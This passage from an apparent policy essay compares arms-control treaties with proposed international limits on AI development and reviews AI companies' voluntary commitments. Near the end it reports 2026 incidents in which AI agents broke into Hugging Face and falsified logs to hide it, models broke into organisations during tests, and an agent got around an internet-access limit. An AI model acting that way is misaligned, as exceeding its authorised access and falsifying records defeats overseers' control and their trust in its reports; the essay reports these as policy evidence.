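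Exposure did not end the programme quickly. American and British leaders and officials raised it with Moscow up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev denied it, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 under American pressure and promised to shut it down. That September, Russia agreed to open its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. The three main military sites were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Western governments had more success by paying to convert the Biopreparat and agricultural sites to civilian work, which also gave them access.

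The convention survived mainly because the victims had little reason to retaliate in kind. The United States had given up germ weapons before there was a treaty, and it could deter a Soviet attack with nuclear weapons. New germ weapons would have added little to its security and might have encouraged poorer countries to make their own. The convention now has 189 parties, and none has ever withdrawn (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). But nobody inspects them, so this record is weak evidence of how many comply.

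### What inspectors found, and what they missed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and commits all other members not to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that those members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency can't punish anyone, but its board can refer a violation to the Security Council.

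Iran built nuclear facilities in secret until an exiled opposition group exposed them in 2002. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that IAEA inspectors then visited and found that Iran had broken its obligations. The inspectors had mostly been checking sites that Iran had declared, so they needed someone else to tell them where to look. But their findings backed up the accusation by the government's enemies and gave the Security Council evidence on which it could impose sanctions.

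In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection in return for relief from those sanctions. The IAEA reported that Iran was complying, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, saying the terms were too weak. Iran continued to comply at first, then exceeded the limits as the sanctions tightened. Good verification could not preserve the deal once the United States no longer wanted it. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

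The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has even stronger inspection powers on paper. A member can demand an inspection of another member at 12 hours' notice, and the inspected country can't refuse. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction, but the convention's investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to use sarin and chlorine. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's right to vote.

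The Syrian government was fighting rebels who could not respond with chemical weapons. Paul Scharre describes the same pattern in the Second World War, in a passage reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Japan used poison gas against China, and Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers, but neither used gas against enemies who could retaliate in kind. The threat of retaliation protects only those who can retaliate, so others depend on outsiders to punish the violator. Syria's loss of a vote was a very small punishment.

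Wasil and colleagues conclude that any agreement on a technology of this kind needs robust verification. The cases support this conclusion, although the first evidence of breaches came from an informer, an exile group and the victims of attacks, and inspectors did more to confirm breaches than to discover them.

### North Korea's two exits

North Korea is the exception, because inspectors themselves caught it. It joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992. Their samples suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. In March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two more sites, North Korea gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, but it suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

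The deal broke down in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing enriched uranium, another route to a bomb. In January 2003, North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the treaty, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution, and claimed that only one day of its earlier notice period remained. Many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, almost 21 years after it joined the treaty.

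The other members had known of the problem for 14 of those years, but they had no punishment they were willing to carry out, since a war would have exposed Seoul, South Korea's capital, to North Korean artillery. UN sanctions after the test did not reverse the programme. Yet no other member has left the NPT. Japan and South Korea, which had the most to fear, have not built nuclear weapons, and both have an American promise of protection.

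### Did the treaty keep the number of nuclear states low?

John F. Kennedy worried in 1960 that as many as 20 countries might be able to build nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. As of 2023 only nine countries had them, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' collection, and three of those acquired them after the NPT took effect. South Africa dismantled its weapons, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up those left on their territory when the Soviet Union dissolved.

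Supporters of the treaty can credit this to inspections and to rules against selling nuclear equipment to countries that refuse them. These let a government forgo the bomb with some confidence that its neighbours are doing the same. Sceptics can credit alliances and threats. Germany and Japan rely on American weapons for protection, so they have less need of their own. Iraq lost its nuclear programme after its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, and in 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret.

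Kennedy's forecast is no help in choosing between these explanations, because it had failed before the treaty existed. There were five nuclear powers at the end of 1964, and governments did not sign the NPT until 1968. Comparing members with non-members doesn't help either, because of the selection bias that also complicates the statistical studies. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and all have nuclear weapons, but they stayed out because they wanted to keep that option.

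Individual decisions are more informative. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s and ratified the NPT in 1975, but it gave up the programme largely because of American pressure, including threats to its alliance with the United States. Sweden is better evidence for the treaty's influence. It had no formal ally to protect it and had done serious work towards a bomb, but it abandoned the effort in the 1960s as the treaty took shape, although cost was also a factor.

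Besides North Korea, at least three members of the treaty (Iraq, Libya and Iran) have worked secretly towards nuclear weapons, and American officials say Syria did too. None of them has built a weapon, and in most of these cases sanctions or military force helped to stop or delay the work. The treaty alone has therefore not restrained determined governments. But it has probably made threats against them more effective, because inspections provide evidence and other countries can accuse them of breaking a promise.

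### The naval treaties: one notice ended the limits for all

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleship fleets. For every five tons that the United States and Britain could each have, Japan could have three, and France and Italy 1.75 each. The powers scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half built, so the treaty required much more than they would have done without it. Some of the rivalry moved to cruisers, which the three largest navies agreed to limit in 1930.

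The treaty had no inspectors. Some governments built ships heavier than they declared, but a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, so rivals had time to respond. The treaty ran to the end of 1936, and any of its five members could end the limits for all of them then by giving two years' notice, without explanation. Japan gave notice in December 1934 because its navy wanted equality with the American and British navies, and the Americans and British refused.

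In 1936 Britain, France and the United States tried to save part of the system by agreeing to keep a limit of 35,000 tons per battleship, with a clause that let them build larger ships if a country outside the agreement did. Japan refused to disclose its plans, and in 1938 the three countries raised the limit to 45,000 tons. By then Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, which weighed more than 60,000 tons. Finke counts the Washington treaty as a relative success, which is fair for its first decade or so. It delayed a race to build battleships, the most expensive weapon of the day, but could not last once Japan preferred to compete.

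### New START expires

A withdrawal can also lead to a new bargain. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. Russia responded by abandoning START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never taken effect. But the two governments had already signed another arms reduction treaty, within six months of the American notice of withdrawal.

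New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, ended on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, although both sides said they would keep to the limits. Without inspections, American officials could say only that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, an assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

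New START allowed one extension, which the two sides used in 2021. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Donald Trump called the offer a good idea but never formally replied. His administration wanted a treaty that also covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START left out, and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join talks, arguing that Russia and the United States, which hold about 86% of the world's warheads, should cut first.

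Some reciprocity remains. A few days after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. Satellite images can show how many missile silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if a race began. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks and set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

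### Leaving the mine ban because of an outsider

Five countries have left the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines, because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal. They said that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland followed for similar reasons, and all five gave six months' notice that summer. The withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 for the Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland, the dates that MAG, a mine-clearance charity, had listed.

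The Mine Ban Treaty doesn't let a country withdraw while it is at war. This rule kept Ukraine in the treaty but did not make it comply. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, and it has made and used anti-personnel mines. The other members replied that the treaty allows no suspension. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that they expressed only "regret" over the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, complained that this was too weak.

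Following their exits, Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The United States never joined the treaty but had largely followed its rules, apart from supplying mines to Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025 its defence secretary lifted the geographic limits on American forces' use of mines.

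So far the withdrawals have not spread. Norway, which also borders Russia, remains a member. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, and the treaty has 162 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals can't explain the increase, since the first took effect four days before the year ended.

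### Whose restraint depended on whom

| Case | What was the defection? | How did others find out? | What did they do? | Did cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet germ weapons** | Concealed breach | Mainly from a defector | Protested in private and sought access | The convention held, but nobody can check compliance |
| **Iran** | Concealed breach | Exiles told them, and inspectors confirmed it | Imposed sanctions, made a deal, and later bombed | The NPT held, but the deal broke down |
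| **Syria** | Use of banned weapons | Attacks, then investigators | Suspended its vote | It held among most other members |
| **North Korea** | Concealed breach, then withdrawal | Inspectors, then its own notice | Bargained, then imposed sanctions | It held among the others |
| **Naval treaties** | Japan's lawful exit | Japan gave notice | Sought new limits, then rearmed | It collapsed |
| **New START** | Russia stopped inspections, and the United States let the limits lapse | Both acted openly | Made conditional promises | Only informal restraint remained |
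| **Mine ban** | Five lawful exits and Ukraine's breach | Governments announced them | Expressed regret | It shrank slightly |

The naval treaty collapsed after Japan withdrew openly and lawfully, while the germ weapons convention survived one of the largest concealed breaches on record. The difference probably stems from why members accepted limits, rather than from whether the defection was open. Each naval power had accepted limits because its rivals did, so Japan's departure removed the reason for everyone's restraint. Under New START, Russia and the United States likewise each accepted limits because the other did. Most members of the NPT and the germ weapons convention were not planning to build nuclear or germ weapons against the state that cheated, so its defection changed little for them.

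The mine ban fits this explanation. The five members that left were among those with most reason to fear a Russian invasion, and their departure did almost no harm to members elsewhere. But these countries had joined between 2003 and 2012, when Russia was already outside the treaty. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the danger seem greater to them, and so made it seem riskier to keep a ban they had been willing to accept without Russia.

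## How far the lessons carry over to an agreement on AI development

An agreement to limit AI development would depend on mutual restraint, as the naval treaties did. Most proposals would cap the computing power anyone may use for training, in which developers create an AI system by running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a leading system may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, while a few can run the finished system. Governments could therefore monitor training much more easily than the use of finished systems. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development.

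### Five points of comparison

An agreement on AI would need fewer states to take part than most of the earlier cases did. The United States and China lead AI development, and Barnett thinks each could bring its allies into an agreement. A handful of factories make virtually all the most advanced AI chips, and most of those chips are in a few large data centres. In these respects, an AI agreement would be closer to the fur seal convention than to the mackerel talks. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and a leading openly available system takes up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a dangerous system leaked, an agreement would have to cover anyone with a few chips.

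Some breaches would be hard to detect. Satellite images and power lines can reveal a large data centre, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that secret ones may be difficult to find. Developers also need less computing power every year to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of the yearly reduction cited by Barnett range from threefold to sixtyfold. If a system takes 100,000 chips to train today, about 11,000 would be enough in two years at the slower rate, and fewer than 30 at the faster one.

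A short breach could also bring far larger gains than in the earlier cases. A fleet that exceeds its quota for a year gets one year's extra fish, but a state that secretly trains a more capable AI system still has it after the others find out, and may be able to use it to develop the next one faster. Finke cites an estimate that American systems are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a breach of less than a year might decide which country leads.

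Members could withhold chips from outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol's members withheld CFCs. Barnett suggests selling chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept inspections, and renting small buyers remote access to chips instead of selling them the chips. Threatening to withhold chips is less effective against a country that can make its own. The main benefit of an agreement, protection from dangerous AI, would reach outsiders whether or not they helped.

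Governments agree much less about the dangers of AI than they did about those of ozone depletion. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, reports that even allies disagree over basic facts about AI. The American government's 2025 AI action plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

### When one breach can win for good

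The gain from a short breach matters most, because reciprocity works only if the victim can still retaliate. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), permanent retaliation deters a breach if δ is at least 0.5. Now suppose that a state that breaks an AI agreement gets 5 in the first year and, with probability *q*, gains such a large lead that it gets 5 every year from then on. Otherwise the other side catches up and both get 1 a year. Breaking the agreement is then worth

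T + δ[*q*T + (1 − *q*)P]/(1 − δ).

Keeping it is still worth R/(1 − δ), so cooperation pays at least as well if

δ ≥ (T − R)/[(1 − *q*)(T − P)] = 0.5/(1 − *q*).

| Chance that a breach wins for good (*q*) | Lowest δ that deters a breach |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 or more | None |

When *q* is one half, a state that cheats can expect an average of 3 a year afterwards, the same as if it had cooperated, so it gains 2 in the first year and on average loses nothing later. If *q* exceeds one half, concern for the future cannot sustain cooperation, and the more a state values the future, the more it gains by cheating. With *q* at 0.6, a breach is worth 2.4 more than cooperation to a state with a δ of 0.5, and 5.6 more to a state with a δ of 0.9. Inspectors can lower *q* by catching a breach before the lead becomes permanent.

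Suppose instead that nobody can win for good and that a race would be disastrous for everyone, so P is −5. The threshold falls to (5 − 3)/(5 + 5), or 0.2, and even a very impatient government would do better by keeping the agreement. If a race is disastrous but a breach might win it, the condition is δ ≥ 0.2/(1 − *q*), and cooperation is possible if *q* is below 0.8.

These results assume that the victim would race in response, which it would do only if falling behind were worse than −5. If a government could get 0 by holding back while its rival raced, it would do better to hold back. Game theorists call this game chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A government that expects its rival to hold back has good reason to cheat. The temptation disappears if an advanced AI system would destroy everyone no matter who built it, because then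 T is also a disaster.

The game governments play depends on what they believe about these numbers, and they may disagree. If one of two governments thinks it can win permanently, the other's fear of disaster won't be enough to sustain the agreement.

### Whether racing serves anyone

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing before arguing against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of thinking. Those who favour racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 for holding back while the other side races. These numbers only rank the outcomes, but if they were actual payoffs in a repeated game, a δ of 0.5 would be enough to sustain restraint. The case for racing therefore also depends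 on the winner gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control of everyone else.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build AGI would necessarily gain that much power. They also argue that racing increases dangers that threaten the winner too, such as losing control of the AI or provoking a preventive attack by a rival that expects to lose. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible, partly because each side's conduct influences the other's. On this view the game is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side holds back if it trusts the other to do the same. Their argument gives leaders reasons to change their minds about racing, but it isn't evidence of how leaders currently see the payoffs.

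Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is much more pessimistic. He compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight points, including verification and ease of entry, and concludes that AI is harder to control. But he assumes that each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute. His claim that entry is easy also fits poorly with Barnett's figures on the chips needed for training. As evidence, he cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, but countries already fighting each other are a poor guide to what rivals at peace might agree to.

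### How the form of an agreement changes the temptation

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, modelled the choice between keeping an AI agreement and breaking it first. They value cooperation at 1, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. Winning the race is worth W, a race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and the first state to defect wins with probability *p* if there is no catastrophe. Neither side gains by defecting if

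W × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

In their example, W is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, so the agreement is stable if the first defector has less than a 74% chance of winning. They chose 10% partly because of a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. For other values, the table uses the same formula to give the highest chance of winning at which the agreement remains stable.

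| Value of winning (W) | 10% risk of catastrophe | 30% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | 100% |
| 5 | 22% | 29% | 40% |

The encouraging result depends heavily on W. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that W could be from 2 to 10 for leaders who value every additional resource. If it were 5, a state with only an even chance of winning would be tempted to defect unless a race was at least 60% likely to end in catastrophe. They concede that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed, so counting both outcomes as 0 makes defection look less attractive than it is.

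The model shows how stronger enforcement can increase the reward for defeating it. Two forms of agreement would both use a secure device attached to each AI chip. In the first, the device reports what the chip is doing but does not block anything. Cheating is easy, but the other side learns of it quickly and can respond, which keeps *p* near one half. In the second, the device blocks forbidden work. Cheating is much harder, but a state that found a flaw in the devices could run forbidden work on its own chips while its rival still could not, so *p* would be higher.

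If an agreement that only requires reporting collapsed, both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could immediately start racing to develop AI. That makes a collapse more dangerous, but it also gives both sides more reason to avoid one.

The leading state has the least reason to join either kind. With W at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, a state with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.08 from racing and 1 from cooperating. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the other side could offer it concessions to make up the difference.

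### Checking what chips are doing

Rivals would first have to find out where each other's AI chips are. Scher and Thiergart, from the same institute as Barnett, describe two ways to do this. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Alternatively, servers around the world could send signals to a chip, and its response times would show roughly where it is. This method reveals less to a rival, but anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location.

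Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because most computing would remain legal. A data centre could keep records of all its work, and inspectors could rerun samples to see whether the records were accurate and whether enough chip time was missing to hide a banned training run. They would need to do this at a computing site that both sides trusted not to leak secrets. Another approach is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 could have fast links to each other but slow links to the outside. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, but not to train a model efficiently with thousands of other chips.

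Inspectors would also need to check any special devices on the chips. If they took apart one in every thousand finished chips, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips and a 99% chance of catching a batch of 5,000.

Scher and Thiergart thought governments could begin physical inspections immediately, but that most other methods needed years of research. Barnett, writing almost two years later, still calls for chip monitoring to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Wilkinson and colleagues say that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential AI models, so inspectors would need methods that reveal very little. Barnett suggests that if nothing better is ready, states could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm it, although they would also lose the benefits of existing AI.

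Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work well, and the exposure of the Soviet and Iranian weapons programmes supports this. But once a state has trained a dangerous system, nobody knows how to verify that it has deleted every copy. An agreement to prevent such systems is therefore much easier to verify than one to eliminate them.

### When to end an agreement, and when it is too late to start one

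Limits on AI would eventually need to loosen if researchers learned to make the technology safe. Finke found that none of the earlier treaties he surveyed set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly say how a dissatisfied member can leave.

For AI, Finke recommends an initial five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it lapse. A member could also leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long, so members would have a chance to respond if an outsider suddenly obtained enough chips. Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

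A four-month notice period is shorter than about 70% of those in a study of 86 international agreements. It would also give the remaining members little warning, since a departing member would already have its chips and could start a banned training run as soon as the notice expired. The fixed term brings back the end-date problem of repeated games, and Finke warns that developers who expected no renewal would spend the last months preparing to race.

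Barnett is more concerned that governments will act too late. He lists 15 ways they could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. The five include further gains in efficiency and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous system. Efficiency gains are hard to reverse because governments can't make researchers forget a cheaper training method, whereas leaders who refuse inspections can later accept them.

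These ratings are Barnett's own judgement, but his main argument does not depend on their exact values, because nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips and to keep chip production concentrated, even if they do not yet want to restrict AI. The Bering Sea pollock treaty shows the harm in waiting until the damage is obvious.

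Barnett is less convincing on enforcement. He expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be willing to punish others. American presidents opposed commercial whaling but chose not to sanction Norway for it, although the stakes were far smaller.

### The dispute over a treaty in 2026

In April 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Barnett's and a prominent advocate of a ban, published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argues that AI far more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone, whichever country built it, so governments should gather the specialised chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He says the ban would have to apply everywhere, because closing one company's or one country's data centres would leave others free to buy the chips and continue. If a state built an unmonitored data centre and diplomacy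 failed, he would want the members to destroy it with conventional weapons, and he wants them to state this clearly in advance. He rejects violence by individuals, which he says could not stop AI development and would harm the cause.

Yudkowsky cites the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it despite their hostility, because neither expected to do well in a nuclear war. A government that agreed with him about AI would see nothing to gain by breaking an agreement. He proposes using force against governments that don't agree with him.

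Critics replied that treaties bind only states with little motive to break them. North Korea joined the NPT but still built a bomb. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994, when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, but later invaded. The critics also argued that governments see AI as a race one side can win, even if that view is mistaken, and that developers could train AI on ordinary processors spread across many sites. In their view, a flawed treaty would be worse than none because it would stop the most careful developers while authoritarian governments continued in secret.

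Defenders of a treaty answered that North Korea took 21 years to test a nuclear weapon, despite wanting one badly. They doubted that scattered processors could replace a data centre, because the chips must exchange data very quickly. They accepted that leaders do not yet see AI as a threat to human survival, but thought mass unemployment or some other upheaval could change this. A more pessimistic commenter blamed the United States, saying its government and leading companies had already decided to win the AI race.

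The critics have a point about motives, since states often join treaties they would have followed anyway, and this inflates the compliance record of other treaties too. But the naval powers badly wanted battleships and still scrapped dozens of ships. The Non-Proliferation Treaty accounts for only part of North Korea's delay in getting nuclear weapons, because the 1994 deal with the United States also contributed. Ukraine's experience supports a narrower warning. Once it had given up its nuclear weapons, it could no longer respond to a broken Russian promise by withdrawing its own restraint.

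Whether a flawed treaty is worse than none depends largely on *q*. Nuclear weapons protected Western countries while the Soviet Union broke the germ weapons ban, but a country that obeyed an AI ban while its rival cheated might have no such protection.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the assumption that a pause would be so hard to arrange. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei run leading AI companies and have all said that AI poses a huge risk. Grace doubts that a joint pause would fail if all four wanted one. They would also need China's leader, but she asks why people assume that neither reason nor incentives could sway him. Yudkowsky argues in his post that if Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. That objection is weaker against a joint pause, but new companies could still buy the chips that the executives'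 companies no longer wanted. The executives could probably start a pause, but they would need governments to maintain it.

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They cite the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter rules for banks. They don't expect a crisis to produce good rules automatically, so they recommend preparing treaty texts and diplomatic channels in advance.

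These examples show that a crisis can help governments cooperate, but not that they always need one. The Montreal Protocol's members acted largely to prevent future harm, although cheap substitutes made this easier. A crisis could also make cooperation on AI harder. A serious accident might convince leaders that a race would be disastrous, but an attack that showed how much power AI gives its owner might convince them that they could win the race.

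## How AI companies and governments have kept their voluntary commitments

AI companies and governments have made promises without a treaty or a crisis to force them. Since 2023 the leading developers have promised to test their systems, disclose risks and in some cases stop work that becomes too dangerous. They face no penalty for breaking these promises. The record covers little more than three years, and most attempts at joint restraint date from the second half of 2026, so it is too short to forecast how a treaty would fare.

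### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) from theft. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

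In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only what the company had published. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. The companies scored 53% on average.

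| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| The nine others that signed in 2023 | 37% to 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

A low score does not prove that a company broke its word, because the scores depend on what companies publish and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company may protect its model weights well but say little about it for security reasons. Eleven companies scored zero on the commitment to secure their weights, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the company scores it describes imply 17%.) Still, for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more.

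Some scores were too high. Companies that don't make audio or images got full marks for labelling them. Meta earned a point for working with two child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

The companies complied most where a promise served their interests. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. As Downs and colleagues would expect, compliance was high where a promise required little.

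Selection also makes the results harder to interpret. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the September group averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The scores can't show what any company would have done without signing.

The wording also left companies room to avoid the commitments without breaking them. The first group's promises covered only models more powerful than any on the market at the time, so on a strict reading, a company whose models never passed that level had promised very little.

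### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and four others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, stating what level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 12 companies with published policies of this kind in 2025, which left eight signatories without one. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a policy, but they can rarely tell whether the company follows it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises because it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March but published the main safety information weeks later. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.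 The Seoul text called for transparency but set no deadline for reporting on each model, so both sides could claim to be right.

Governments are poorly equipped to settle such disputes. Chatham House notes that most regulators lack the computing power and staff to test leading models, so they rely on what developers report or the access developers choose to give. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major companies spend in a week.

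### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic went further than most companies by promising to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. The news outlets Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

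Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Countries face the same problem when they consider cutting pollution on their own. Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. A pause was always going to hurt a company most when rivals were close behind, so a pledge that is dropped in that situation gives others little to rely on. In treaty terms, this was an open and lawful withdrawal, so governments and rivals at least know not to count on a pause.

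A rule that requires a company to pause only when it has a large enough lead also can't produce a joint pause by itself. Suppose company A is two months ahead of companies B and C, and all three believe they need four months to make their next models safe. If each will pause only when it leads by more than four months, none will pause, because A's lead is too short and B and C have no lead. If each promised to pause when the other two did, and could check that they had, all three could stop and A would keep its two-month lead.

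### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. In July, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents ran on OpenAI models, were taking part in a safety exercise, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Other incidents followed or came to light over the next two months.

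| Company and month | What it stopped | What had happened | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of training | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks for the training |
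| OpenAI, September | All other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use of tools | An agent in training got around a limit on internet access | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | No new date reported |

Each of these companies paused after losing control of its own systems, when it had reason to fear lawsuits, regulation and further accidents. None of the pauses depended on what a competitor did. Anthropic paused six months after dropping its general promise to do so, which suggests that the incidents mattered more than the written policy. These cases are evidence that companies will sometimes stop for their own reasons, but they provide very little evidence about reciprocity.

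The August pauses also lasted only two weeks, about a fifteenth of the seven-month American lead over China that Finke cites, although a company's American rivals may be much closer. OpenAI's September pause could have set it back further, because it had no fixed end. A harder test would be whether a company continued a long pause while a rival overtook it.

Most of what outsiders know about the pauses comes from the companies. OpenAI described the August pause in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The reason for the September pause is unclear from the news coverage. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, linked it to the agent that evaded the internet limit, whereas the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The research groups METR and Redwood Research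 published reports on the Hugging Face attack, but those reports don't verify that training stopped afterwards.

### Promises that answered other promises

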